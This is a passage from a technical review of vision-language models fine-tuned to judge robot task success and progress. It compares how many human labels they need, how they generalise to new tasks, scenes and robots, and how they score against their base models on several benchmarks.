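| 10 | 86% | 28% | 0% | 91% | 13% | 5% |
| 25 | 95% | 8% | 2% | 97% | 0% | 7% |

Five recordings produced almost all of the improvement. Some of it came from learning the answer format rather than from judging robots better, because the untuned model often failed to answer yes or no and a few examples were enough to teach it to do so.

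The dip at ten recordings is probably noise. Luo took three success images and five failure images from each training recording. If the 100 test images had the same mix, about 37 showed success, and the extra misses on the cloth task amount to about five images.

Nobody judged the outcomes of these recordings. Like Yang and colleagues, who built the RoboFuME practice system, Luo labelled the last three images of each demonstration as successes. Five random images from before the last ten were labelled as failures. Five recordings therefore gave 40 labelled images, and the human work was driving the robot through the task five times.

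This makes the result less impressive than it looks. If Luo labelled the test images by the same rule, the scores show only that the judge can tell a finished demonstration from an unfinished one. Yang and colleagues' judge, trained on similar labels, missed most of the successes when the robot practised on its own. A handful of demonstrations may therefore be too few for judging a robot's own clumsy attempts, even if they are enough for recognising how a demonstration ends.

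### Labels from another laboratory

Luo also tried to replace local recordings with 400 from the Bridge dataset, which shows a different arm in kitchens and on other tabletops. The table gives the results on the UR5 cloth task.

| UR5 recordings | Bridge recordings | Balanced accuracy | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 95% | 8% |
| 0 | 400 | 52% | 94% |
| 25 | 400 | 90% | 17% |

The judge trained only on Bridge classified almost everything as a failure. Adding the Bridge recordings to the local UR5 recordings made the judge slightly worse than training on the UR5 recordings alone. Luo explains that the two datasets are too different and that training favoured the less relevant one. In the mixed set, 16 of every 17 recordings came from Bridge, so giving the UR5 recordings more weight might have prevented the decline, but Luo didn't test this.

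The Bridge recordings were more useful for judging the robot they showed. Most of the 400 showed different tasks, and the judge reached 70% on 25 new Bridge recordings with unfamiliar instructions. A judge that Luo trained on two UR5 tasks didn't generalise to the other two. A laboratory that expects new tasks would therefore probably do better to spread its labels over many tasks, although Luo's two datasets also differed in robot and size.

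Local labels are also less useful when the images change. Luo altered the test images of the cloth task in ten ways, such as rotating, blurring and brightening them. Balanced accuracy fell from 95% to 75%, and the judge missed about half the successes. Rewording the instruction lowered balanced accuracy by only one point. If real changes have similar effects to these digital edits, a laboratory that moves its camera or changes the lighting may have to label again.

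Tuning a separate classifier for specific scenes is acceptable when a robot stays in one place, and AutoEval, the policy-testing system, takes this approach. Such a classifier can also supply labels for training a judge that covers more scenes. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues include 8,677 failed attempts from AutoEval in Robometer's training data, and those outcomes presumably came from AutoEval's classifiers rather than from people watching each attempt.

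### Labels for checking the judge

Even a judge that learns from five recordings needs a labelled test set, and this can take more work than the training. If the judge's accuracy is $a_s$ on $n_s$ true successes and $a_f$ on $n_f$ true failures, and the test episodes are independent, the standard error of its balanced accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{a_s(1-a_s)}{n_s}+\frac{a_f(1-a_f)}{n_f}}$$

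Suppose a judge correctly labels 95% of successes and 95% of failures. With 100 of each, the standard error of its overall accuracy is about 1.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±3 points. With 20 of each, the interval is about ±7 points, and a laboratory can't tell a judge that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 90%.

Comparing two judges requires an even larger set. On 268 test episodes from the SO-101 arm, Chen found that tuning raised balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2%. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 3.0 to 11.5 points, so tuning almost certainly helped on that robot, but how much is uncertain. Successes can also be slow to collect. If a policy succeeds 5% of the time, a person has to label about 2,000 of its attempts to find 100 successes.

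### Marking the stages of a long task

A single verdict gives very little information about a task that takes minutes, such as folding a T-shirt. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of two robot arms folding shirts, in which annotators marked the frames where each stage began and ended. In 500 recordings they marked five stages: grabbing the shirt, moving it to the centre, flattening it, folding it and putting it in the corner. In 200 others they marked eight stages, splitting the folding into smaller steps.

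These marks replace the assumption that progress rises steadily with time. For a frame in stage $k$, the progress label is

$$y_t = P_{k-1} + \bar\alpha_k \tau_t$$

Here $\bar\alpha_k$ is the average share of a recording that stage $k$ takes, $P_{k-1}$ is the total share of the stages before it, and $\tau_t$ is the fraction of the current stage that has passed. In the five-stage recordings, grabbing and moving took 5% each and flattening took 25%. A frame halfway through flattening therefore gets $0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.225$, and a shirt that has just been flattened always gets 0.35. Chen, Yu and colleagues point out that if labels depended only on elapsed time, the same flat shirt could get anything from 0.2 to 0.8, because the number of motions needed to flatten it depends on where it lies and how it is crumpled.

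SARM leaves CLIP frozen and trains a small network of about 60 million weights on CLIP's output, so it isn't a tuned VLM in the sense used here. But it provides rare evidence of what detailed annotation adds. The team held back a tenth of the recordings, trained versions of the model on different annotations, and had each version sort 36 new policy rollouts into successes, partial successes and failures. The rollouts included 12 of each.

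| Training labels | Recordings | Rollouts sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Eight stages | 180 | 20 of 36 |
| Five stages | 450 | 32 of 36 |
| Both | 630 | 35 of 36 |
| Elapsed time only (ReWiND) | 630 | 27 of 36 |

The eight-stage version was the weakest, despite having the most detailed labels. Chen, Yu and colleagues attribute this to its smaller and less varied recordings, which didn't prepare it for fumbled grasps and attempts to recover. The comparison doesn't isolate variety, because that version also had fewer marked stages in total, about 1,400 against 2,250. Still, for a fixed amount of annotation, coarse marks on many recordings seem more useful than fine marks on a few.

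ReWiND learned from the same recordings as the full SARM model, but its progress labels came from elapsed time. It sorted eight fewer rollouts correctly. Some of the difference may come from SARM's design, which first predicts the stage and then the progress within it. On a shorter task, unloading dishes from a rack, SARM sorted only two more rollouts correctly than ReWiND, 30 against 28. Stage marks may therefore matter mainly for long tasks whose timing varies a lot.

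After training on these recordings, the model also scored 200 hours of folding demonstrations, far more than the annotators had watched. Most of that footage would have been impractical to label by hand. For a simpler simulated task, lifting a cube, the team annotated only 100 recordings.

### Where broad judges get their labels

Developers of broad judges use large datasets, but the number of training episodes is a poor measure of how much human judgement went into them. The table separates episodes whose outcome a person assessed from those labelled another way.

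| Judge | Training episodes | Outcome assessed by a person | Source of the other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuccessVQA, household | 546,887 | all | none |
| SuccessVQA, gears | 101,789 | all, for six tasks each | none |
| RoboReward | 45,072 | 7,337 from RoboArena | demonstrations assumed successful, rewritten instructions, shortened videos |
| Robometer | 1,059,370 | 12,379 from RoboArena, and up to 7,337 more in RoboReward's data | mainly demonstrations, with simulated failures and automatic rollouts |
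| RoboJev | 52,598 | 1,388 from ArmnetBench, and some from RoboArena | demonstrations, failure datasets, and 10,216 verdicts from other AI models |

Du and colleagues used only human labels. The gear tasks had six annotations per episode, or more than 610,000 in total. The 2026 judges cover many more robots with a small fraction of that human effort.

People assessed about 16% of RoboReward's training episodes. Lee and colleagues also report a total of 54,135 examples, which includes the validation and test sets. In their introduction, they describe all of these examples as automatically generated, but 9,337 are RoboArena rollouts with human scores. The human check of the test set made the test more reliable but did not contribute to training the model.

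The two RoboArena figures for Robometer add up to at most 1.9% of its training set. The true share is probably lower. Both figures come from the same source, so they may overlap, and Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues count a recording separately for each instruction and sometimes for each camera. More than 100,000 of Robometer's failure-related recordings come from simulators. Its comparisons between attempts needed no new annotation.

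The human-labelled share of RoboJev's data is harder to determine. Its largest group, 28,170 episodes, comes from the same sources as Robometer and includes some human-scored rollouts. The 1,388 ArmnetBench episodes are under 3% of the total, but they show the same kind of arm and some of the same tasks as the SO-101 test, so they may account for much of the improvement on that test.

Varied natural failures are scarcer than labelling time, since somebody has to run imperfect policies on many different robots before anyone can score the attempts. The time it takes to judge an attempt isn't the developers' main reason for avoiding human labels. ArmnetBench's operator needed roughly 10 seconds per attempt. At that rate, labelling as many attempts as are in RoboReward's training set would take one person about 125 hours, and Robometer's million episodes would take nearly 3,000. Unfamiliar recordings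 would take longer to watch, but even at a minute each, the RoboReward-sized set would take about 750 hours, which a funded laboratory could manage.

### What more data adds

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues report the closest thing to a learning curve for a broad judge, although they varied the recordings, not just the human labels. They used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well three versions of Robometer ranked attempts in unfamiliar scenes.

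| Training data | Ranking ($\tau$) |
|---|---|
| RoboReward's 45,072 episodes | 0.55 |
| Robometer's collection without failed attempts | 0.54 |
| Robometer's full collection, 1,059,370 episodes | 0.64 |

The full collection is more than 23 times the size of RoboReward's, and it improved the ranking by 0.09. Without its failed attempts, it did no better than RoboReward's, which contains both human-scored and artificial failures. The collections differ in robots and tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. But it suggests that adding hundreds of thousands of successful demonstrations does little for a judge already trained on many, and that developers should focus on failures.

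The value of a label also depends on the base model. Flamingo and MiniGPT-4 started near 50%, so almost any relevant training helped. Newer models start much higher, as Chen's did on the SO-101. Lee and colleagues see a similar pattern on RoboArena. Tuning reduced their 8-billion-parameter model's average error from 0.847 to 0.768, less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, even though the training data included 7,337 human scores from the same platform.

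None of this shows how much the human scores contributed. In their data comparisons, Lee and colleagues removed artificial failures but never the RoboArena scores. The RoboArena rollouts might be essential to RoboReward, or a few hundred of them might work as well as all 7,337.

### Examples in the prompt

A laboratory with very few labels could skip training and put its labelled attempts in the prompt. Du and colleagues tried this on the Ego4D videos, where four examples raised Flamingo's balanced accuracy by 2 points, while fine-tuning raised it by 12.

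The comparison favours fine-tuning because the tuned model had a whole training set and the prompted model had only four examples, so it doesn't show which method would make better use of the same four labels. Flamingo is also an old model, and a current one may learn more from its prompt. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues cite newer work in which adding failed attempts to the prompt brought a VLM's rewards closer to human ones.

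The two methods could also be combined. Du and colleagues suggest tuning a judge on gear insertion and then showing it a few examples of removal in the prompt, but they didn't test this. If it worked, a laboratory could adapt a broad judge to a new task without further training.

### Measuring the value of human labels

The main data comparisons for RoboReward, Robometer and RoboJev don't vary the number of human labels while keeping everything else fixed. A first version of that experiment wouldn't need new labels, because Lee and colleagues have released their data. Researchers could keep the same demonstrations and artificial failures and train the same base model with 0, 500, 2,000 and 7,337 RoboArena scores. They would need to keep the number of training steps constant and repeat each run several times, since the differences may be small.

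That would show the value of human scores on the DROID setup, which produced all of RoboArena's rollouts. To learn about other robots, researchers would need natural attempts from many laboratories, with at least two people judging each attempt. They could then divide 10,000 labels in different ways, such as 2,000 on each of 5 setups, 500 on each of 20, or 100 on each of 100. They should test the model trained on each split on the same set of natural attempts, from robots that appear in none of the training sets.

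Researchers could use the same test robots to measure how much local labelling a broad judge still needs. They could give the judge 0, 5, 25 and 100 labelled attempts from each new robot, once as examples in the prompt and once as training data, and do the same with the untuned base model. If the broad judge needed only five local labels to match a base model with a hundred, its training would have saved each new laboratory 95 labels per setup. If both needed a hundred, the laboratory could start from the base model just as well.

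## How well do tuned judges handle new tasks, scenes and robots?

Developers of broad judges hope that a laboratory with a new task, room or robot will need few or no labels of its own. Two teams have built tests of this from held-out recordings. RoboRewardBench, by Lee and colleagues, uses instructions that were not in the training data, but its recordings come from laboratories that also supplied training data. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested Robometer in new rooms with new camera positions, and some of the robots were missing from its training data.

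### New instructions, familiar laboratories

RoboRewardBench has 2,831 episodes from 23 datasets and 14 embodiments. Models score each episode from 1 to 5, and the overall MAE gives every dataset equal weight. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues reported results for 22 models, including these eight.

| Model | MAE, all 23 datasets | MAE, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
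| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (untuned) | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B (untuned) | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Fine-tuning cut the 8-billion-parameter model's overall error by about a quarter. The gain was 0.234 on the 22 demonstration datasets, where developers constructed the failures, but only 0.079 on RoboArena's natural attempts. Training on robot data doesn't guarantee good judgement. Google trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 for robotics, including estimating progress, but it did slightly worse than the untuned Qwen3-VL 8B.

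RoboReward ranks first but is nearly tied with GPT-5 mini. Its overall MAE is only 0.026 lower, and GPT-5 mini has the lower error on 12 of the 23 datasets. One dataset, recorded with a wheelchair-mounted arm, has only 19 test episodes, so an extra four points of error on one of them would raise a model's overall MAE by 0.009, about a third of RoboReward's lead.

The ranking also includes no general-purpose models newer than December 2025. Stronger ones have appeared since, so RoboReward may no longer lead. Newer models weren't reliably better at this task, though, since GPT-5.1 (error 0.901) and GPT-5.2 (0.887) both did worse than GPT-5.

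All 23 test datasets also supplied training episodes, so a test video may show the same arm, camera and kitchen as thousands of training videos. The benchmark therefore measures how well a judge handles new instructions in familiar places, and provides very little evidence of how well it handles new robots.

Even the instructions may be less new than they seem. Lee and colleagues split the episodes by the descriptions that came with the datasets, and some of those contain spelling mistakes, such as "palce dishes in the dish rack". If another episode in the same dataset has the correct spelling, one could end up in the training set and the other in the test set. A held-out instruction might also differ from a training instruction by only one word. Readers can't tell from the overall score how many test tasks are substantially new.

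### Where tuning helped and where it didn't

The average hides large differences between datasets. The table shows seven of these datasets, and its last column gives the lowest MAE that any of the 22 models achieved on each.

| Dataset | Robot and tasks | Training episodes | Qwen3-VL 8B | RoboReward 8B | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Pick Place | xArm, moving objects | 2,384 | 0.540 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
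| Freiburg Franka Play | Franka, blocks and drawers | 2,856 | 1.385 | 0.473 | 0.473 |
| LSMO | Cobotta, reaching past an obstacle | 97 | 1.423 | 0.493 | 0.465 |
| Stanford HYDRA | Franka, coffee, toast and dishes | 507 | 1.000 | 0.890 | 0.495 |
| UCSD Kitchen | xArm, kitchen objects | 393 | 0.895 | 0.947 | 0.705 |
| Austin VIOLA | Franka, laying a table and making coffee | 167 | 0.700 | 1.200 | 0.100 |
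| UTokyo xArm Bimanual | two xArms, reaching for and unfolding a towel | 161 | 1.085 | 1.394 | 1.000 |

RoboReward 8B beat its base model on 19 datasets, tied on one and did worse on three: UCSD Kitchen, Austin VIOLA and UTokyo xArm Bimanual. Each of these three contributed fewer than 400 training episodes. RoboReward 8B beat the base model on all 17 datasets that contributed more than 400, though by only 0.012 on one of them.

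This pattern suggests that a tuned judge is most reliable when its training data includes many examples from the same laboratory. LSMO is a clear exception, since it had the largest gain despite having only 97 training episodes. Its task, reaching a target, is simple, and the judge may have learned to score it from other datasets.

The four datasets on which RoboReward 8B made its largest errors involve towels, coffee machines, ovens and assorted kitchen objects. Some are hard for every model, such as the two-armed towel tasks, where none of the 22 models had an MAE below 1.000. Others are hard only for the tuned judges. On Austin VIOLA, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an MAE of 0.100, while tuning raised the error of the 4-billion-parameter model from 0.600 to 1.933. That dataset has only 60 test episodes, but a change that large is hard to dismiss as chance.

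The type of robot explains little of the variation in error. With a single xArm, RoboReward 8B's error ranges from 0.100 on UCSD Pick Place to 0.947 on UCSD Kitchen. With a Franka arm, it ranges from 0.396 to 1.200. Datasets that use the same arm differ in objects, cameras, tasks and amount of training data, and any of these could matter more than the arm.

### New rooms and some new robots

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues argue that earlier tests of broad judges mostly reused robots, camera angles or scenes from training. They recorded their own test set in six settings at the University of Southern California (USC), MIT and the University of Texas at Dallas. Operators recorded failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at tasks such as folding a towel, unzipping a pencil case, stirring a pot and putting bread in an oven. The paper's text gives a total of 976 recordings, but the counts in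 its table of datasets add up to 571.

Two of the six settings use a Franka arm and one uses an xArm, both of which are in Robometer's training data. The other three use a Trossen, an SO-101 and a pair of Koch arms. According to the paper, the Trossen and SO-101 aren't in the training data, and the Koch arms aren't in the paper's list of training robots either. The six settings can therefore be used to compare familiar robots with new ones, all in new scenes.

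The team's main measure is $\tau_a$, which shows how well a judge's final scores order failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at the same task. It is a version of Kendall's $\tau$ in which a tied pair counts as neither right nor wrong but stays in the total. If a judge orders six pairs of attempts correctly, orders two wrongly and gives two pairs equal scores, its $\tau_a$ is $(6-2)/10 = 0.4$.

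The table shows the average over all six settings, then separate averages for the three with familiar robots and the three with new ones. A robot is "familiar" if it appears in the training data of Robometer and RoboReward.

| Judge | All six | Franka and xArm | Koch, Trossen and SO-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Robometer, RoboReward's data only | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
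| RoboReward 4B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Robo-Dopamine 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| GVL with GPT-5 mini | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| VLAC 8B | 0.05 | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| ReWiND, Robometer's data | 0.01 | −0.07 | 0.10 |

Robometer ranks attempts most accurately, and does about equally well on familiar and new robots. If it never gave two attempts equal scores, a $\tau_a$ of 0.64 would mean it ordered 82% of pairs correctly. That is useful for sorting recordings, but it would still score the worse attempt higher in almost one pair in five.

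The table doesn't compare the judges entirely fairly, because several ran under conditions that didn't suit them. RoboReward scored each frame separately, although Lee and colleagues trained it on whole videos, and its five possible scores make ties more likely. Robo-Dopamine ran without the goal image that its full version uses. GVL shuffles a video's frames and has a VLM estimate the progress in each one. GPT-5 mini did poorly with this method but came second on RoboRewardBench, where it scored ordinary videos, so the same model can apparently do well or badly depending on what it is asked to do.

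ReWiND is a more informative comparison because the team trained it on Robometer's data. This small network works from fixed descriptions of the images and instructions, without a pretrained VLM. It ranked attempts no better than chance, and enlarging a similar network to 500 million parameters didn't help, so a million robot recordings were evidently not enough by themselves. Much of Robometer's ability to work in a new room probably comes from its pretrained VLM, although Robometer is also several times larger than the enlarged network.

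### How far apart are successes and failures?

A judge can rank attempts correctly and still give them nearly equal scores, which makes it hard to choose a cut-off. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues therefore also measured the average difference between the final scores of successful and failed attempts at the same task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.08 when training used progress targets alone. It rose to 0.24 when training included comparisons between attempts, and to 0.32 when the comparisons included real failures.

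Even a gap of 0.32 is modest. If failures average 0.4, for example, successes average 0.72, and individual attempts vary around both averages. A cut-off that works for a towel may fail for a pencil case.

The team also removed parts of the training one at a time and measured the effect on the six new settings.

| Training | Ranking ($\tau_a$) | Success–failure difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full Robometer | 0.643 | 0.320 |
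| Without success prediction | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Without suboptimal attempts | 0.585 | 0.235 |
| Without mismatched instructions | 0.560 | 0.260 |
| Without reversed videos | 0.480 | 0.150 |

Reversed videos made the largest difference, even though some of them show physically impossible events. They may help because the better and worse clips come from the same recording, so the judge can't use the room or the robot to tell them apart. The smaller drops in the table might be noise.

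Robometer can also compare two videos directly. When the videos showed attempts of different quality at the same task, it chose the better one 82.5% of the time. A prompted GPT-5 mini, which received only the last frame of each video, did so 55.5% of the time. When the videos showed different tasks, Robometer chose the one that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time.

Identifying a robot's task in a new room therefore seems much easier than judging how well the robot did it. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because the team sampled 500 comparisons in each setting, but the 24 USC Franka recordings listed in the dataset table make at most 276 different pairs.

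The team also tested how well Robometer detected failures in 100 recordings of a familiar Franka setup in new scenes. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Robometer averaged 0.81 over seven tasks, against 0.74 for RoboReward 4B. Its scores ranged from 0.58 for folding a towel to 0.94 for moving a banana. The robot was the same throughout, so this variation comes from the tasks and the way they failed.

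These numbers don't measure how much accuracy Robometer lost by moving to new rooms. Measuring that loss would require its ranking score on real attempts in familiar rooms, but the team's test set for familiar datasets contains only simulated failures. In successful videos, Robometer's progress scores correlate with time slightly better in the new settings (0.94) than in the familiar datasets (0.92). Unfamiliarity is unlikely to make a judge more accurate, so the new videos are probably easier to follow.

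### New wording for the same request

A dependable judge should return the same verdict for "put the mug in the sink" and "place the cup in the basin". *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests this by keeping a robot recording fixed, changing only the description of the goal, and checking whether the score changes.

The benchmark has two measures. *Flip Rate* is how often a paraphrase reverses the verdict the judge gave with the original instruction. *Score Crossing Rate* is how often a recording gets a success-level score with one paraphrase and a failure-level score with another. Suppose a judge scores ten recordings with five paraphrases each, and one paraphrase reverses the verdict on each of four recordings. The Flip Rate is 4 out of 50, or 8%, but the Score Crossing Rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%.

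The paper reports that current VLM reward models can be brittle to small changes in wording. In reinforcement learning, a robot could then receive a reward for a movement under one instruction but not under another that means the same thing.

That finding is compatible with Luo's, whose judge lost only one point of balanced accuracy when he reworded an instruction. Accuracy can stay the same while individual verdicts change. If new wording turns five correct verdicts into errors and five errors into correct verdicts, ten verdicts change with no effect on accuracy. A judge can also be consistent but inaccurate, for example if it marks every attempt as a failure, whatever the wording.

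One possible reason for such brittleness is the rewritten instructions in RoboReward's training data. Each new instruction for a video has a different score, and the prompt that generates them forbids paraphrases. The automatic check also rejects loose names for objects, such as "sandwich slice" for a piece of toy cheese, though it allows "cloth" for "towel". A judge trained on this data gets few examples in which the wording changes but the score stays the same, so it learns that a change of wording usually changes the score. Adding paraphrases with identical labels would be an easy remedy to try.

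The amount of detail in an instruction can also affect a judge's scores. In an example from Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, Robometer scores a recording of a robot making coffee. Predicted progress stalls and sometimes falls when the instruction is brief, but rises steadily when the instruction lists the steps, such as picking up the pod and closing the lid. This is only one selected example, but it suggests that users should describe long tasks in detail.

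### Which kind of novelty is hardest?

New tasks seem hardest for tuned judges, at least when they involve ideas absent from the training data. In Du and colleagues' tests, balanced accuracy fell by about 26 points on such tasks in the simulated household, and by 4 to 8 points when they moved the camera on their real robot.

A new task can also be easy if it resembles old ones. The version of Robometer that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained on simulated household tasks achieved a ranking score of 0.986 on one suite of tasks from its training and 0.919 on a held-out suite. The held-out tasks included closing a drawer and closing a microwave, which probably resemble much of what the model had seen. The team created the failures by adding random noise to the movements of successful demonstrations, so the failures may also have been easy to recognise.

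New scenes probably come second, but the size of the loss is uncertain. Du and colleagues found a small loss, but they tested only one new camera position over one basket. Luo's judge lost 20 points on digitally altered test images. Robometer works reasonably well in new rooms, but there is no score for familiar rooms to compare against, so we don't know how much it lost.

A new robot seems to add the least difficulty once a judge has trained on many others. Robometer's ranking scores on familiar and new robots differ by only 0.01, and it chose the better of two attempts 83% of the time on familiar robots and 82% on new ones. Luo's judge barely beat chance on a UR5 after training only on the Bridge recordings, but those recordings covered a single type of robot, and the room and tasks changed too.

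The order of scenes and robots could easily change with more data, because each half of the Robometer comparison has only three settings and the tasks differ between them. Robometer's best and worst results on any robot both came from robots that were not in its training data. It scored 0.87 on the SO-101, where the tasks were mostly simple pick-and-place, and 0.48 on the Koch arms, where the recordings span about 20 tasks.

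## Is a tuned judge better than the untuned model outside its training data?

On the evidence so far, a tuned judge is usually no better than its untuned base model outside its training data. The most direct test runs both models on the same recordings, from laboratories that supplied no training data. Navasardyan and colleagues did roughly this for five judges in September 2026, and Chen did it for his own judge, RoboJev, a month later. None of the six clearly beat its base model on unfamiliar recordings overall, and at least two did clearly worse. Developers report gains from tuning, and many are real, but they come mostly from tests that resemble the training data.

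### Five tuned judges and their base models

The FailBench test set has 2,197 robot attempts (1,176 failures and 1,021 successes) from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and 2 with simulators. About 75% of the failures happened naturally. The team kept the sources' outcome labels, checked about a quarter of the episodes by hand, and replaced any episodes whose labels were wrong or ambiguous. They then tested 13 models: six general-purpose VLMs, two VLMs trained for robot work in general, and five judges tuned to detect robot failures.

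Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest balanced accuracy, 77%, averaged with equal weight over 13 sources. The average excludes the remaining source, REFLECT, because it has no successes. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a much smaller open model, scored 69%. The best tuned judge, Guardian, scored 63%, below every general-purpose model except a 2-billion-weight version of Qwen3-VL.

That ranking doesn't show the effect of tuning, because the general-purpose models differ from the judges in size and design. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore also ran each judge's base model with the same prompt, settings and images.

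| Tuned judge | Base model | Tuned | Base | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 62.7% | 62.9% | −0.2 |
| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 61.9% | 67.5% | −5.7 |
| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 58.7% | 67.5% | −8.8 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 51.4% | 55.5% | −4.0 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | PaliGemma2-3B | 50.3% | 50.6% | −0.3 |

All five judges scored below their base models. With samples of this size, the standard error of a difference is about 2 points if the episodes are independent, so RoboReward and ViFailback did clearly worse than their base model, RoboFAC probably did worse, and the other two differences are too small to distinguish from noise. The FailSense result is weak evidence about tuning, since both models performed at about chance.

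Although Guardian tied with its base model overall, it beat the base model by 29 points on edited BridgeData V2 recordings and by 16 points on UR5-Fail, two sets that Guardian's own developers released. On the other 11 sources, Guardian averaged 59.6%, compared with 63.9% for its base model.

### Judges that nearly always give the same answer

RoboFAC scores near 50% on unfamiliar data, but it does about as poorly on its own dataset. When Navasardyan and colleagues ran it on 60 recordings from that dataset, it labeled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures, a balanced accuracy of 53%. The RoboFAC paper had reported an accuracy of 80.6%.

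The developers' test set has 960 failures and only 244 successes. A judge that catches every failure and recognises 2 successes in 30 would have an accuracy there of

$$\frac{960}{1204}\times 1+\frac{244}{1204}\times\frac{2}{30}\approx 0.811$$

which almost matches the published figure. A judge that always answered "failure" would get 79.7%. The published score and the near-chance score therefore describe the same behaviour, and the base model did better on those 60 recordings, with 68%.

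ViFailback has the same bias, and its own test set is even more lopsided, with 445 failures and 55 successes. A model that always answers "failure" would score 89% on that set.

General-purpose models tend to err the other way, by passing failed attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of Google's Gemma-4-31B and found that it often identified the point in doubt and then passed the attempt anyway. For a toy left at the mouth of a drawer, the model wrote "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" and never answered. This was an informal reading of one model's mistakes, but it fits the results on REFLECT's 30 staged failures, where Gemini 3 Flash missed 18 and Gemma missed 8. RoboReward, which is tuned, missed all 30, so tuning doesn't reliably remove the bias towards success.

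Tuned and untuned models both judge some outcomes poorly. One source shows a Franka arm assembling small parts on a task board, where success can depend on whether a part is fully seated. None of the 13 models scored above 60% on it, and the average was 52%. The relevant evidence may cover only a few dozen pixels, so the team had a model pick out the region that mattered and cropped the images to it. Cropping raised Gemini's average over all sources from 77.3% to 79.7% without any training. On the assembly recordings, it raised Gemini's score only from 56.7% to 59.1%, and the best result there from any of these experiments was 65%. Four of the sources also recorded force or sound, which might show contact that the cameras miss, but none of the models used them.

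### The same comparison for RoboJev

Chen compared only one tuned judge, RoboJev, with its base model, JEV-27B-VL, and gave both the same images and task text. The base model had already been tuned to make decisions before any robot-specific training, so it didn't need the robot labels to learn the answer format.

| Test | Episodes | Balanced accuracy, base | Balanced accuracy, RoboJev | AUROC, base | AUROC, RoboJev |
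|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 arm, all tasks | 268 | 88.1% | 95.2% | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| SO-101 arm, two tasks left out of training | 80 | 91.3% | 92.5% | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Unseen laboratories and robots | 459 | 79.4% | 78.2% | 0.900 | 0.890 |

Tuning helped a lot on the robot seen in training, but nearly all of the gain came from tasks also seen in training. The tasks left out of training have 80 episodes, 40 successes and 40 failures, so an improvement of 1.25 points means one more correct verdict. The base model already did well on those tasks, so RoboJev had little room to improve.

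On unseen laboratories and robots, RoboJev's AUROC was 0.009 lower than the untuned model's, with a 95% interval from 0.022 lower to 0.003 higher. Tuning may have done slight harm or made no difference, but the interval rules out a useful gain on these recordings. The recordings come from eight combinations of institution, robot, camera and scene, and one combination supplies 218 of the 459 episodes, so a different mix of laboratories could give a different result.

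An earlier version of RoboJev, which received four frames instead of ten, showed the same pattern. Its balanced accuracy on the SO-101 was 92.4%, against 87.7% for the base model with four frames. On unseen laboratories and robots, it scored 76.1% and the base model 77.4%.

A judge tuned without safeguards would probably do worse than these results suggest. A version trained without Chen's penalty for moving away from the base model's answers had an AUROC of 0.847 on unseen laboratories and robots, which is 0.053 below the base model's.

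Chen trained each version only once, so part of the difference between them may be luck. His intervals account for the choice of test episodes but not for variation between training runs or laboratories. He also looked at the test sets while developing the judge. That usually makes results look better, so the lack of a gain on unfamiliar robots is more convincing than the gain on the familiar one.

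### Calibration on unfamiliar robots

Many uses of a judge depend on its probabilities, not just on how it ranks recordings. For example, a laboratory might keep every recording that scores above 0.8 and send the rest to a person. RoboJev's probabilities were reliable on the SO-101, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.032. The error rose to 0.148 on unseen laboratories and robots, so its probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points on average.

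The Brier score rose from 0.033 to 0.162. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so a judge that always output 0.5 would score 0.25.

The errors on unfamiliar robots were often in one direction: attempts succeeded more often than RoboJev's scores implied. The temperature setting can't correct this, because it never moves a score across 0.5. Suppose that 60% of the attempts with a score of 0.4 are successes. The correction then has to add a constant $c$ to the log-odds:

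$$c=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}-\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6}\approx 0.81$$

Choosing the cut-off $c$ requires labelled attempts from the new laboratory, even if the judge ranks attempts well without them. Chen also suggests using local labels to pick a cut-off.

It is unclear whether tuning caused the poor calibration on the unfamiliar robots, because Chen doesn't give the base model's ECE for them. On the SO-101, where the base model's ECE was 0.114, tuning improved calibration.

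RoboJev was well calibrated (ECE 0.027) on 135 videos from many different people in the robotics community, so an unfamiliar source doesn't always ruin calibration. However, Chen had set aside 65 other videos whose outcome was unclear, and a judge's stated uncertainty matters most on videos like these.

### Why do developers report gains?

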